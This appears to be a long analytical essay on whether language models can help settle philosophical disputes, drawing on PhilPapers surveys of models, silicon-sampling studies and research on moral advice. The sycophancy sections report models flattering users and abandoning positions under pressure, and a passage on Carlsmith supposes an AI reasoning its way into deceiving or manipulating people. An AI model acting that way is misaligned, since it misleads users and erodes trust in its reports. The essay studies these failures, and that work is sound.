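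Smith's argument is weaker if good arguments have even a modest pull. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of philosophers who start with the right answer keep it, and that 20% of those who start with the wrong one come round. If a share *s* start out right, the average chance of ending up right is

0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*.

This exceeds one half once *s* is above about 43%, so a large profession could reach a correct majority view even if most of its members started out wrong. But Smith is correct that nobody knows these figures for a question still in dispute. Her argument works well against anyone who relies only on how many philosophers hold each view.

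This argument works less well against evidence that people gave up views they were attached to, because myside bias inclines people to keep such views. Smith mentions Frank Jackson, who abandoned his own famous argument against physicalism. She replies that bias is only a tendency, and that it explains why such conversions are rare. If that is why they are rare, many conversions in one direction would be informative.

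Logical positivism is the usual example of a philosophical dispute that ended, and the people who came to reject it included some who had every motive to defend it. Its central principle seems to be meaningless by its own standard, because it is neither true by definition nor testable by observation. A. J. Ayer, who had made the movement famous in English, later said that nearly all of it was false. Like most agreement in philosophy, this was agreement that a view was wrong.

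Smith's argument implies that people should ignore a philosophical verdict whose only support is agreement among many models, or among many philosophers who use them. It does not show that AI must have myside bias, because that bias comes from emotional attachment to a belief, and a model might have none. But models learn from text written by people with such attachments, and the people who rate their outputs have convictions too, so developers would have to show that a model was free of the bias before its agreement could count for much.

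### Two imaginary communities

Helton (2024) argues in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* that lasting agreement would be a bad sign in at least some areas of philosophy. She asks readers to imagine two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members at any time and a history of centuries or even millennia.

In the convergent community, nearly everyone agrees on the big questions. They might accept, for example, that free will is compatible with determinism and that morality is wholly a matter of producing pleasure. In their books and at their conferences, they argue only about which version of each view is best. In the divergent community, people defend every position they can think of, including that they themselves don't exist. Whenever a consensus forms, a new generation soon overturns it.

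Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the convergent community, though she doesn't claim to know what. The agreement itself may not be the fault, since closed minds could be causing it. The divergent community, on the other hand, might be ideal for all we know. She then considers several ways to explain her reaction away:

- Readers may just prefer what is familiar. But many philosophers complain about how much their field disagrees, so they don't seem attached to the present state of affairs.
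- Readers may be picturing a regime that punishes dissent. Helton's reaction persists even when she supposes that everyone is free to disagree.
- The community may regard the remaining disputes as its central questions. In that case, she replies, it is neglecting deep questions for shallower ones.
- Its members may all have reasoned well and arrived at the same place. Helton cites Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who argue that people with different starting points can remain apart even if they use reflective equilibrium, or the probability calculus, perfectly.

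An opponent can still say that the convergent community is ideal and we merely fail to imagine how. Helton answers that Leonardo da Vinci could sketch flying machines centuries before anyone could build one. If we can't even roughly picture how better versions of our methods would lead a whole community to well-founded agreement, our methods are probably the wrong ones. She calls this view "philosophical primitivism" because it puts today's philosophers in the position of people who lived before science. She finds it so unappealing that she would rather conclude that an ideal community would not converge.

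That last step is the weakest. Alchemists would have hated to hear that no refinement of their methods could turn lead into gold, but it was true. Dai already believes something close to primitivism, since he thinks philosophers don't yet understand what makes their own reasoning correct. An optimist could also accept primitivism and hope that AI will supply the missing tools.

The convergent community also looks healthier when we describe it in more detail. Suppose its members could give a short argument for each shared view, as anyone can now give Russell's argument against Frege's system, and every newcomer tried to refute these arguments and failed. Nobody thinks logicians are closed-minded because they all reject Basic Law V. Helton would probably reply that we can't imagine such arguments for the big questions. That may be true, but it would show only that the arguments we have now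 fall short.

Her conclusion is limited. She allows that philosophers of chemistry might rightly converge, and that many people in applied ethics want others to agree with them. She also thinks the actual profession is partly a convergent community. Liam Kofi Bright pointed out to her that hardly any academic philosopher defends anarcho-primitivism, the view that people should abolish large-scale technology, although it is coherent and has some merit.

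If Helton is right, philosophers should use AI to widen the range of views they consider. They could ask a model for the best case for anarcho-primitivism, or for any other position with too few defenders to get a hearing. This would be useful even if she is wrong, because philosophers can't converge on the true view without considering it. A model that steered every user towards the majority view would narrow the range.

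Helton also questions whether all philosophers are looking for answers. Nozick wrote that he did not think it important to believe that the explanations in one of his own books were correct. The philosopher Ward Jones says that philosophers want attention from their colleagues more than agreement. Helton suspects she was drawn to the subject partly by its "shocking endlessness".

### Philosophy as something people do

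If philosophy is valuable mainly as an activity, an AI that did it for people could destroy that value. *Two Cultures of Philosophy*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, invited readers to discuss the claim that anyone who thinks AI could improve philosophy is mistaken about a central point of philosophy, and the opposing claim that anyone who thinks it could not is making such a mistake.

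The dispute became practical in August 2026. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a largely AI-written article that the philosopher Simon Goldstein had submitted as an experiment, and then banned such work. Later that month, Kaufman attacked colleagues who use AI in their research in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*.

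Kaufman, a retired philosopher, has heard people ask who would care how a cure for cancer was found, so long as it worked. He thinks this comparison treats philosophy as a collection of truths, which he says it has never been. Philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia, and supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. In his view, philosophy is much more like literature. It expresses a particular person's history, outlook and voice, so it matters whose ideas they are. He also thinks beauty, value and obligation presuppose feelings that software lacks. He sees philosophy as a conversation, and thinks people abandon it when they choose to sit alone with a chatbot despite having two dozen colleagues to talk to.

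The philosopher David Wallace replied that people have made irreversible progress on some old philosophical questions, such as whether matter is made of atoms, and that these questions then ceased to be part of philosophy. He also said that the rejection of slavery looks like a permanent gain in ethics. Another participant doubted that philosophers deserve credit for the rejection of slavery and warned that a moral consensus can quickly flip. These objections have some force against Wallace's claim about ethics, but they don't affect his example of atoms.

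Someone else put a dilemma to Kaufman. If philosophy contains no truths at all, not even small ones such as "this view is incompatible with that one", it is hard to see the point of it, except as a good game like chess. If it does contain such truths, a capable AI could surely help to find them. The comparison with chess partly supports Kaufman, because people still play for enjoyment and to learn, even though computers have beaten the best human players for decades. But people who only want to know the best move ask a computer.

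Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of value. Wallace asked whether the worth of *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, lies mostly in its effect on readers or in the process of writing it. Mitchell-Yellin, another participant, answered that this may differ for the author and the reader. Someone who has a model write her book loses the understanding she would have gained by writing it herself, while her readers may lose nothing. But readers also have their own thinking to do. One participant argued that working out for yourself why an act is wrong can change how you see its possible victims, and that reading a complete answer from an AI won't.

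Readers may have another reason to care who wrote a text. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that expert authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth considering, even if a model could have produced the same words. This is sensible advice for busy people, but only while models are less reliable than experts. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take the opposite side in *Publishing Robots*. They hold that journals exist mainly to spread significant contributions to philosophy, and they would let journals consider an AI's manuscript if at least one human sponsored it.

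Kaufman's most durable point is that even a correct answer from an AI may not give people philosophical understanding. Someone who learned from a reliable AI that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would know what to do, but she might have no idea why. People who want to understand the problem would still have to work through it, perhaps by arguing with an AI.

### Questions that may have no answer for every reasoner

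Some philosophical questions have deadlines, though others, such as Newcomb's problem, can stay open for another century. In his January 2026 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation. A highly capable AI will be able to predict and steer people much better than a parent can steer a child or an advertiser a customer. It will constantly have to judge whether a way of talking to someone respects that person's freedom to decide. Often it won't be able to ask, because people may not understand the situation, there may be no time, or the AI may know that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no.

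Such an AI has to extend human concepts to cases no human has faced. Carlsmith thinks that a good deal of philosophy involves doing this, as when Gettier's readers had to decide whether someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock knows the time. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because he suspects that for some questions, especially in ethics, there may be no objectively correct way to proceed.

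Carlsmith suggests that the way people reach reflective equilibrium, including how much weight they give to intuitions, may depend on human psychology. If so, a different kind of reasoner could follow the same process just as carefully and reach a different conclusion without making a mistake. He extends this suspicion beyond ethics. When science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether some of our old concepts still apply. He considers this plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it.

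He expects advanced AIs to know very well how humans would reflect, but getting the AIs to reflect that way when they act is harder. An AI might begin with a commitment to honesty, conclude after reflecting that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and start deceiving people. Small differences matter less, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in nearly every case, and so could an AI whose idea of honesty was a little alien. Problems are more likely in unusual cases, and an AI that talks to people it can easily steer will meet many of those.

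Carlsmith would therefore train AIs more on good examples of people extending a principle to a situation they actually face than on academic papers. He would also let AIs reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps even modify themselves, in closed settings where researchers could study the views they reach.

Giving an AI human habits of reflection would do little to break a stalemate. One-boxers and two-boxers both reason in human ways and endorse their conclusions on reflection, so the AI could end up on either side or remain undecided. Carlsmith accepts that someone would have to choose whose way of reflecting the AI should follow. His proposal would be more useful for stopping AIs from settling questions in ways that people would reject.

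The proposal also fits some questions better than others. Whether God exists doesn't seem to depend on anyone's psychology. If an AI that reflected differently from humans came to a different conclusion about God, at least one of them would be wrong. It could be the humans, in which case training AIs to think as people do would pass on people's mistakes.

A question with no single right answer can still have wrong ones, just as a poem with several good translations can still be translated badly. Carlsmith notes that direct brainwashing is obviously manipulation, whereas emotional rhetoric is a harder case. People also don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. An AI could make progress on a dispute by showing that some answers fail under every way of reflecting that people take seriously, even if several answers remain.

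People sometimes have to act before philosophers have narrowed the remaining views to one. Legislatures make laws on abortion while philosophers dispute whether a fetus is a person. Carlsmith worries about decisions that would be harder to reverse, such as early rules for settling space or for governing the world after advanced AI arrives. Good policy in those cases may depend on having reasonable degrees of confidence in the rival views. This is a more modest goal than agreement, and AI might help with it.

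Carlsmith puts decision theory on the same list, because AIs that approach it badly could do great harm in conflicts and negotiations. An AI whose opponents can predict its behaviour may face choices much like Newcomb's problem, but with higher stakes. If its developers haven't decided how it should choose, it will act on whatever view its training happened to produce.

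## How language models' answers compare with philosophers' survey responses

Several people have given language models the PhilPapers Survey to find out what philosophical views training has produced. Some let the models answer for themselves, while others told each model to answer as a particular philosopher would, which tests how well it can imitate the profession. The results can differ. For example, a model could imitate one-boxers and two-boxers on Newcomb's problem equally well, yet choose one box whenever it answers for itself.

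### The answers models give for themselves

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, which excerpts his account, reports that most of the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market models such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok as having different outlooks.

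The models also favoured veganism or vegetarianism over eating meat, and they tended to treat reasons, not value, as the basic concept for explaining what people ought to do. Freeborn finds their answers close to the views of two overlapping groups: Bayesian rationalists, who treat beliefs as probabilities that people should update as evidence comes in, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

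In an informal survey from early 2026, the author put the questions to several models five times each, at their default settings, and compared the pooled answers with those of philosophers.

| View | Models | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what exists have answers, but shallow ones that depend on how we use words (deflationary realism) | 83% | 28% |
| There is a hard problem of consciousness, about why brain activity comes with any experience at all | 90% | 62% |
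| People should revise their racial categories | 83% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, which the author considered the strongest models tested, chose one box in Newcomb's problem every time. In every run, every model chose to divert the trolley and not to push the man off the footbridge. All the models also accepted that some knowledge is a priori, or independent of experience. The author suggested that this might be because models have no senses, but most philosophers accept a priori knowledge too. When asked whether philosophers have found out much, the models leaned towards "a little", while philosophers leaned towards "a lot".

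These percentages count runs, and five runs of one model should not be treated as five separate respondents. If the survey had covered six models, 83% could have meant that five always gave one answer and the sixth always gave another. Some models' answers did vary between runs. GPT-4o, for example, rejected immortality in four of its five runs.

Much of the agreement could come from models repeating the most popular answer. Only a bare majority of philosophers favour physicalism, for example, but if every model gives the leading view, the models will be unanimous. Something like this may have happened in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a small experiment from January 2025 on five models that have all since been replaced by newer ones. When asked how they would answer if they had opinions, all five chose compatibilism, moral realism, physicalism and diverting the trolley,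 which are also the leading answers among philosophers.

Newcomb's problem is an exception to this pattern. Slightly more philosophers favour two boxes than one, yet four of the five models took one box. Google's Gemini 1.5 took both, arguing that one-boxing assumes the past prediction causally influences the present, but the case for one-boxing makes no such assumption. Models learn from far more than philosophy journals, so the other four may have picked up one-boxing from the general public, which leans that way. They may also have judged the argument for it stronger. Neither survey is large enough to show whether more capable models take one box more often.

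Some of the 2025 answers also fit together badly. Grok-2 chose consequentialism but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge. A consequentialist can defend that choice, for instance by citing the fear such killings would spread, but Grok-2's answer cited only that ethical intuition often opposes pushing him. GPT-4o chose virtue ethics but also chose to push the man, because it gave more weight to minimising harm. A model that picks a plausible reply to each question separately can easily give answers that nobody has thought through as a set.

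Models show a similar lean on practical choices. *The AIs seem like EAs*, an informal test whose title refers to effective altruists, asked ten versions of 2026 models where they would give money. Eight put global health first, while Grok 4.1 put it fourth. When asked about the morally best jobs, seven of the ten listed "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), but none ranked it above fourth. One reader warned that Claude can see a user's personal settings even in a private chat. An effective altruist who ran such a test might therefore get answers that suited effective altruists.

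Models that give the same survey answers may still behave differently when given a task. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady's test of models from four companies on 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. Three models classified each response by majority vote as more consequentialist or more deontological, so those labels depend on the judgement of systems much like the ones tested. The difference between refusing and obeying is easier to see, and it probably reflects what each company trained its models to do.

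### How wording and pressure change the answers

GPT-4o chose to push the man off the footbridge in a January 2025 survey but refused in all five of its runs in the 2026 survey. The two surveys had differently worded instructions, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between, so the reason for the change is unclear. Whatever the reason, one survey is not enough evidence to report "GPT-4o's view" of the case. Freeborn is also cautious about calling such answers beliefs, noting that models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure in conversation.

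Researchers have turned PhilPapers questions into a test of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to favour. Perez and colleagues released the questions in 2023, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses a sample of 300. In each question, the user gives a short self-description that expresses an opinion, and the model chooses from a list of answers. The researchers count an answer as sycophantic if it matches the user's opinion.

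This rule counts honest agreement as flattery. A model that gave compatibilist answers whatever its users thought would look sycophantic if tested only on compatibilists. Even a model that always chose option A would match the user's answer on 120 of the 300 items, or 40%. A fairer test would ask each question twice, once with a compatibilist user and once with a libertarian, and count how often the answer changed.

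The way a user phrases an opinion can affect whether a model agrees with it. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. "I'm sure that taking both boxes is irrational" should therefore get more agreement than "Is taking both boxes irrational?" Another study it cites, on factual and medical topics, found that objections with citations were the most effective at making models give way. If the same is true in philosophy, a determined user could probably get a model to agree with almost any position, because philosophers have published a defence of nearly every one.

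Models also become more agreeable when they are talking to the person whose view they are judging. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent verdicts on online posts with the verdicts they gave when replying to the users who wrote the posts. The posts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and another where people defend unpopular opinions. Every model's verdicts shifted significantly. Models that had independently disagreed with an opinion often told the user that they partly agreed, and those that had partly agreed often moved to full agreement or took no position.

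The surveys of models' philosophical views resemble the independent verdicts, since nobody in them has a stake in the answer. But a committed two-boxer who asks Claude about Newcomb's problem may get a quite different answer from the one the survey recorded.

Language models vary widely in how well they resist pressure to change their positions. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested how long models kept their side of a debate while a user kept disagreeing for up to five turns. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, lasted 4.97 turns on average and rarely switched sides. Larger models gave way less than smaller ones. Developers' training sometimes weakened this resistance. When users pressed unethical views on Qwen-2.5-72B, the version trained only to predict text held out for 1.77 turns on average, compared with 1.32 for the version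 trained to follow instructions.

A model that never changes its answer will ignore good objections along with bad ones, so firmness alone is not a sign of good judgement. One user reported a debate in which GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism until Opus conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better argument, or Opus may have been more ready to concede. Repeating the debate with the sides reversed would help show which. If Opus conceded again, this time as the realist, its first concession would be no evidence for realism.

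### How well models imitate philosophers

Some researchers want to use models in place of people in surveys. In *silicon sampling*, they describe a real person to a model and ask it to answer as that person would. If this worked for philosophers, it would be an inexpensive way to find out how the profession might respond to a new question or argument. Earlier studies found that models could reproduce many patterns in the American public's political opinions.

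Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave each language model profiles of 277 professional philosophers who had posted their views on PhilPeople. The profiles included each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not their opinions. They then asked the model to answer 100 survey questions for each philosopher. They coded the answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept" and calculated the variance for each question, the average squared distance from the mean answer.

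| Who answered | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher. Llama 3.1 8B did so on seven, including the Sleeping Beauty problem. More capable models did not always come closer to the human variance, since GPT-5.1 had the lowest variance of all.

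The models also linked philosophers' views too closely to their specialisms. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding a biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism. Both concern biology, but the PhilPapers Survey found no significant link between them. Shi and Haupt contrast the 0.93 with 0.29, the strongest correlation they report for the 1,785 people in the full survey. The strongest in their own smaller sample was 0.57, which is still far below 0.93. This is a fairer comparison, because the largest of several thousand correlations tends to be higher by chance when there are fewer people.

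Some of the models' stereotypes have a basis in fact. Most philosophers of religion are theists, and GPT-5.1's answers reflected this, with a correlation of 0.88. Shi and Haupt count this as a match, although 0.88 is about three times the strongest correlation they give for the full survey. The exaggeration is easier to measure in other cases, such as that of specialists in ancient philosophy, who were 26 percentage points more likely than other respondents in the full survey to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points.

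Models predicted individual philosophers' answers best on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether other people have minds. They did worst on immortality and on arguments for God's existence. On the four questions about religion, Llama 3.1 8B's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is worse than answering 0.5 every time, which would give an error of at most 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error on the same questions was 0.19.

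Philosophers' views on different questions are also correlated in ways the models mostly missed. Physicalists, for example, tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were correlated, both among philosophers and for each model. The models' patterns only weakly resembled the philosophers', with a correlation of 0.16 at best between the two sets of figures. Models tended to group questions by topic. For instance, the main division among GPT-4o's simulated philosophers was largely over consciousness and the mind, whereas the main division among real philosophers involved questions from logic, metaphysics and other fields.

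Part of the loss of variety comes from how Shi and Haupt ran the models. They set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects a model's replies, to zero, so each model gave its likeliest answer every time. Suppose a model knew that 60% of philosophers with a certain background are compatibilists. At temperature 0, it would answer "compatibilism" for all of them, and the other 40% would disappear from the results even though the model's knowledge was perfect. In general,

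variance among philosophers = average variance among philosophers with the same background + variance between backgrounds.

Temperature 0 removes the first term, which is probably much the larger, because a correlation of 0.29 means that a specialism accounts for only about 8% (0.29²) of the variation in a view. An imitator with perfect knowledge of the profession might therefore have shown even less variety at temperature 0 than these models did. The exaggerated effects of specialism are better evidence of a fault in the models, because they show that too much of the remaining variety came from the job descriptions. Shi and Haupt recommend repeating the test at other temperatures.

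The missing answers make the comparison harder to interpret. The philosophers left 81% of the possible answers blank, because they answered only the questions they chose. The models left between 30% and 64% blank. People may prefer to answer questions on which they have strong views, which would raise the human variance. The models' blanks are harder to explain. Shi and Haupt attribute them to refusals and unreadable replies, but report that they could read every reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the most blanks.

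The tests of specialisms have a more basic problem, because the sample of 277 contained fewer than five specialists in the fields that Shi and Haupt use as their main examples of false stereotypes. That is too few to show whether philosophers of biology favour the biological view, so the evidence for those examples comes mostly from the full survey. North Americans were also overrepresented, making up 74% of the sample but 50% of the survey's respondents.

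Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by *fine-tuning* it, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They paired each of 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers with its opposite and trained the model to favour the real answer. The range of correlations between questions became much more like the human range, and the measured difference fell by 60%. But the average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for every philosopher.

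The method may explain this side effect. If a philosopher's background does little to predict her view on a question such as abortion, training on many pairs of backgrounds and answers mainly teaches the model which answer is more common. At temperature 0, the model then gives that answer for everyone. Shi and Haupt mention other possible causes, including too few training examples. More examples might help, but they would not explain why two philosophers with the same background disagree.

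An earlier study seems at first to contradict these results. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. Each real and simulated person rated 30 statements about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). The average ratings of the real and simulated participants differed by only 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. On the statement "Electrons exist", the physicists and their imitations were 0.3 points apart.

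The result for philosophers is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts stated each philosopher's position in the debate. The prompts for physicists gave only their field, type of work and years of experience, so the model had to supply the opinions. The model had not seen the answers in training, since OpenAI released it before the survey came out. It also reproduced the real physicists' tendency to be more realist than the philosophers, though the difference was about half as large as in the survey.

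The averages hide a loss of disagreement similar to the one Shi and Haupt found. Real people's ratings either spread across the whole scale or clustered at one end, while the simulated ratings clustered around the middle of their own range. If half of a group rates a statement 0 and the other half rates it 100, the average is 50, and a model that answers 50 for everyone matches it exactly. The simulated respondents also favoured one side of the debate more consistently than the real ones did. This could mean that the model reasons more carefully than people do, but it could equally result from the model playing a stock character.

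To study a stalemate with simulated philosophers, a researcher needs them to disagree as real philosophers do. Otherwise, the researcher might test a new argument about Newcomb's problem, see the simulated philosophers converge, and wrongly conclude that the argument would resolve the disagreement among real ones.

### What agreement among models proves

If ten models choose one box when they answer for themselves, it is tempting to treat them as ten experts who have independently reached the same verdict. Their agreement is worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes, and statisticians have a standard formula for how much less. Suppose each of *n* models makes errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

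*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent errors would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten models whose answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2 ≈ 1.2).

| Correlation between errors | 10 models are worth | 1,000 models are worth |
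|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding models soon stops helping, because the total cannot exceed 1/*r*. The 0.8 figure is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation directly in philosophy, because that would require knowing which answers are errors.

The formula applies to averages, but unanimous votes behave in much the same way. In the earlier example, five AIs each had a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers. With ten such models and independent errors, a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that in 80% of cases all ten models inherit one answer from a shared source, which is itself right 60% of the time, and that they judge independently in the other 20%. The correlation between any two models is then 0.8, and the probability that a unanimous verdict is right is

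(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 60%.

Asking the other nine models would have added almost nothing.

Models share more than the human writing they learn from, because some developers also train them on text that other models wrote, and companies steer their models towards similar ideals, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and not taking sides too strongly. Discussing a question together doesn't make the models independent either. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that systems made up of several models lose variety. In one online thread from February 2026, agents running on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT argued about whether an AI's helpfulness is a kind of dishonesty. Their positions started far apart and ended much closer together, but partly because the agents granted that each other's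 metaphors captured something.

Models could also agree because they reason well. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that training can make models' outputs more alike by making them more accurate, which is no cause for concern, but can also narrow the range of views people encounter. When models agree on factual questions, it is often because they are accurate. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a comparison of models from five companies on ten polarising statements, including one about whether the Earth is 6,000 or about 4.5 billion years old. Grok's answers resembled the others', though xAI markets it as a dissenter. Shared training data helps models get the Earth's age right, because most of what scientists have written on the subject is correct.

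Language models are trained on arguments for both sides of philosophical disputes such as Newcomb's problem, so exposure to those arguments doesn't explain why a model always picks the same side. The model may be repeating the more common answer in its training data, giving an answer it learned in its developer's later training, or choosing the side whose argument it evaluates as stronger.

The departures from majority opinion are the best evidence for the last explanation. Models that simply followed the majority of philosophers would choose both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would favor deflationary realism less often. One-boxing, concern for animals and donations to global health are all popular among the online rationalists and effective altruists that Freeborn mentions, and those groups have written a great deal of freely available text. A one-boxer may reply that the rationalists reasoned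 well too, which is possible, but a two-boxer has no reason to accept that, so citing the models returns the two sides to their original dispute.

*How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* gives more direct evidence that developers' training shapes models' opinions. It found that a developer's training on human feedback considerably changed the stated opinions of its early language models. Larger models mostly responded to the training faster, but size had no strong effect of its own. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence led the models to their views, although the models were old and the author had to guess what one graph measured.

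Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) note that studies have repeatedly found that most of the more recent commercial models still lean liberal, and that the causes remain unclear. The models' answers in favor of revising racial categories may be part of the same pattern. Their answers against pushing someone off a footbridge could come from training against endorsing violence, and their answers that philosophers know little could come from training to be modest. If philosophers do know little, that is also a reason not to put much trust in the models' philosophical answers.

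For now, shared text and similar training seem more likely than good reasoning to explain most of the agreement, but the surveys can't rule out good reasoning. Researchers could learn more by giving models the questions before and after the developer's final training. If one-boxing appeared only afterwards, the developer's choices would be the likely cause. Researchers could also measure how often models make the same mistakes in mathematics or forecasting, where the answers can be checked, and use the result as a rough estimate of *r*.

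A new philosophical problem would be a stronger test, because models couldn't have read anyone's opinion of it. Someone could invent a choice that separates causal from evidential decision theory but looks nothing like Newcomb's boxes, keep it off the internet, and put it to models from several companies. They could vary the wording, and the answer the user claims to favour, to see whether the models' choices were stable. If the models still agreed, they would not be repeating a popular answer to that problem, but they might share a habit learned from human text, such as choosing whatever has the highest expected payoff. A two-boxer would say that this habit is what misleads people in Newcomb's problem.

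## How good models' philosophical arguments are, and who can judge them

A model that always takes one box in Newcomb's problem may have a good argument for doing so, a bad one or none, so someone has to read and grade what it writes. Some researchers have asked whether a model sounds like a philosopher, and others whether readers like its writing. Fewer have asked whether it reasons well, which matters most for breaking a stalemate and is the hardest to test.

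### Sounding like a philosopher

An early test comes from *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

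Experts on Dennett's work identified his answers 51% of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did nearly as well, at 48%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The researchers call this an indirect measure of quality. A model can pass for Dennett by reproducing his favourite positions and turns of phrase, and it would do worse if it gave a good argument that he would never have made. The test penalises the originality needed to break a stalemate. But it shows that even GPT-3 could write short answers that people who knew the subject well did not find obviously foolish.

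### Pleasing readers

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and the only ratings that did not differ significantly were those for nuance.

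The study's title accurately calls the expertise "perceived," because the raters were people recruited online who had no answer key. They could judge whether advice was correct only by their own opinions, which favors advice that most people already agree with. While the study was still a preprint, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such investigations with a grain of salt, given how difficult the column's questions are.

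Style may also explain part of the result. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which, and preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that they preferred the model's style. It also notes that the human texts came from undergraduates and that there were only ten pairs of texts.

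Making the styles more alike is one way to reduce this problem. For the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies before asking it about 20 of his dilemmas. They also looked for raters with experience of ethical decisions. But they asked the raters which advice was more useful, and useful advice can rest on a false moral premise.

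Since developers train models on people's preferences, a high rating from the public mostly shows that this training worked. It is much weaker evidence that a model could find a flaw in the case for two-boxing.

Using models as judges does not solve this problem. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested them on long debate speeches that people had already rated. The larger models often agreed with the human ratings but tended to be harsher, especially on weak speeches. The study also suggests that recent models may write better argumentative speeches than humans, but models scored those speeches because the human ratings predated them. The study covered only single speeches, whereas a philosophical stalemate consists largely of replies.

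This harshness contrasts with Drucker and Mahowald's finding that most of the errors models made when judging counterexamples were lenient. A model's bias as a grader seems to depend on the task, so researchers can't measure it on one task and use the result to correct the model's grades on every other.

### What philosophers got from using models

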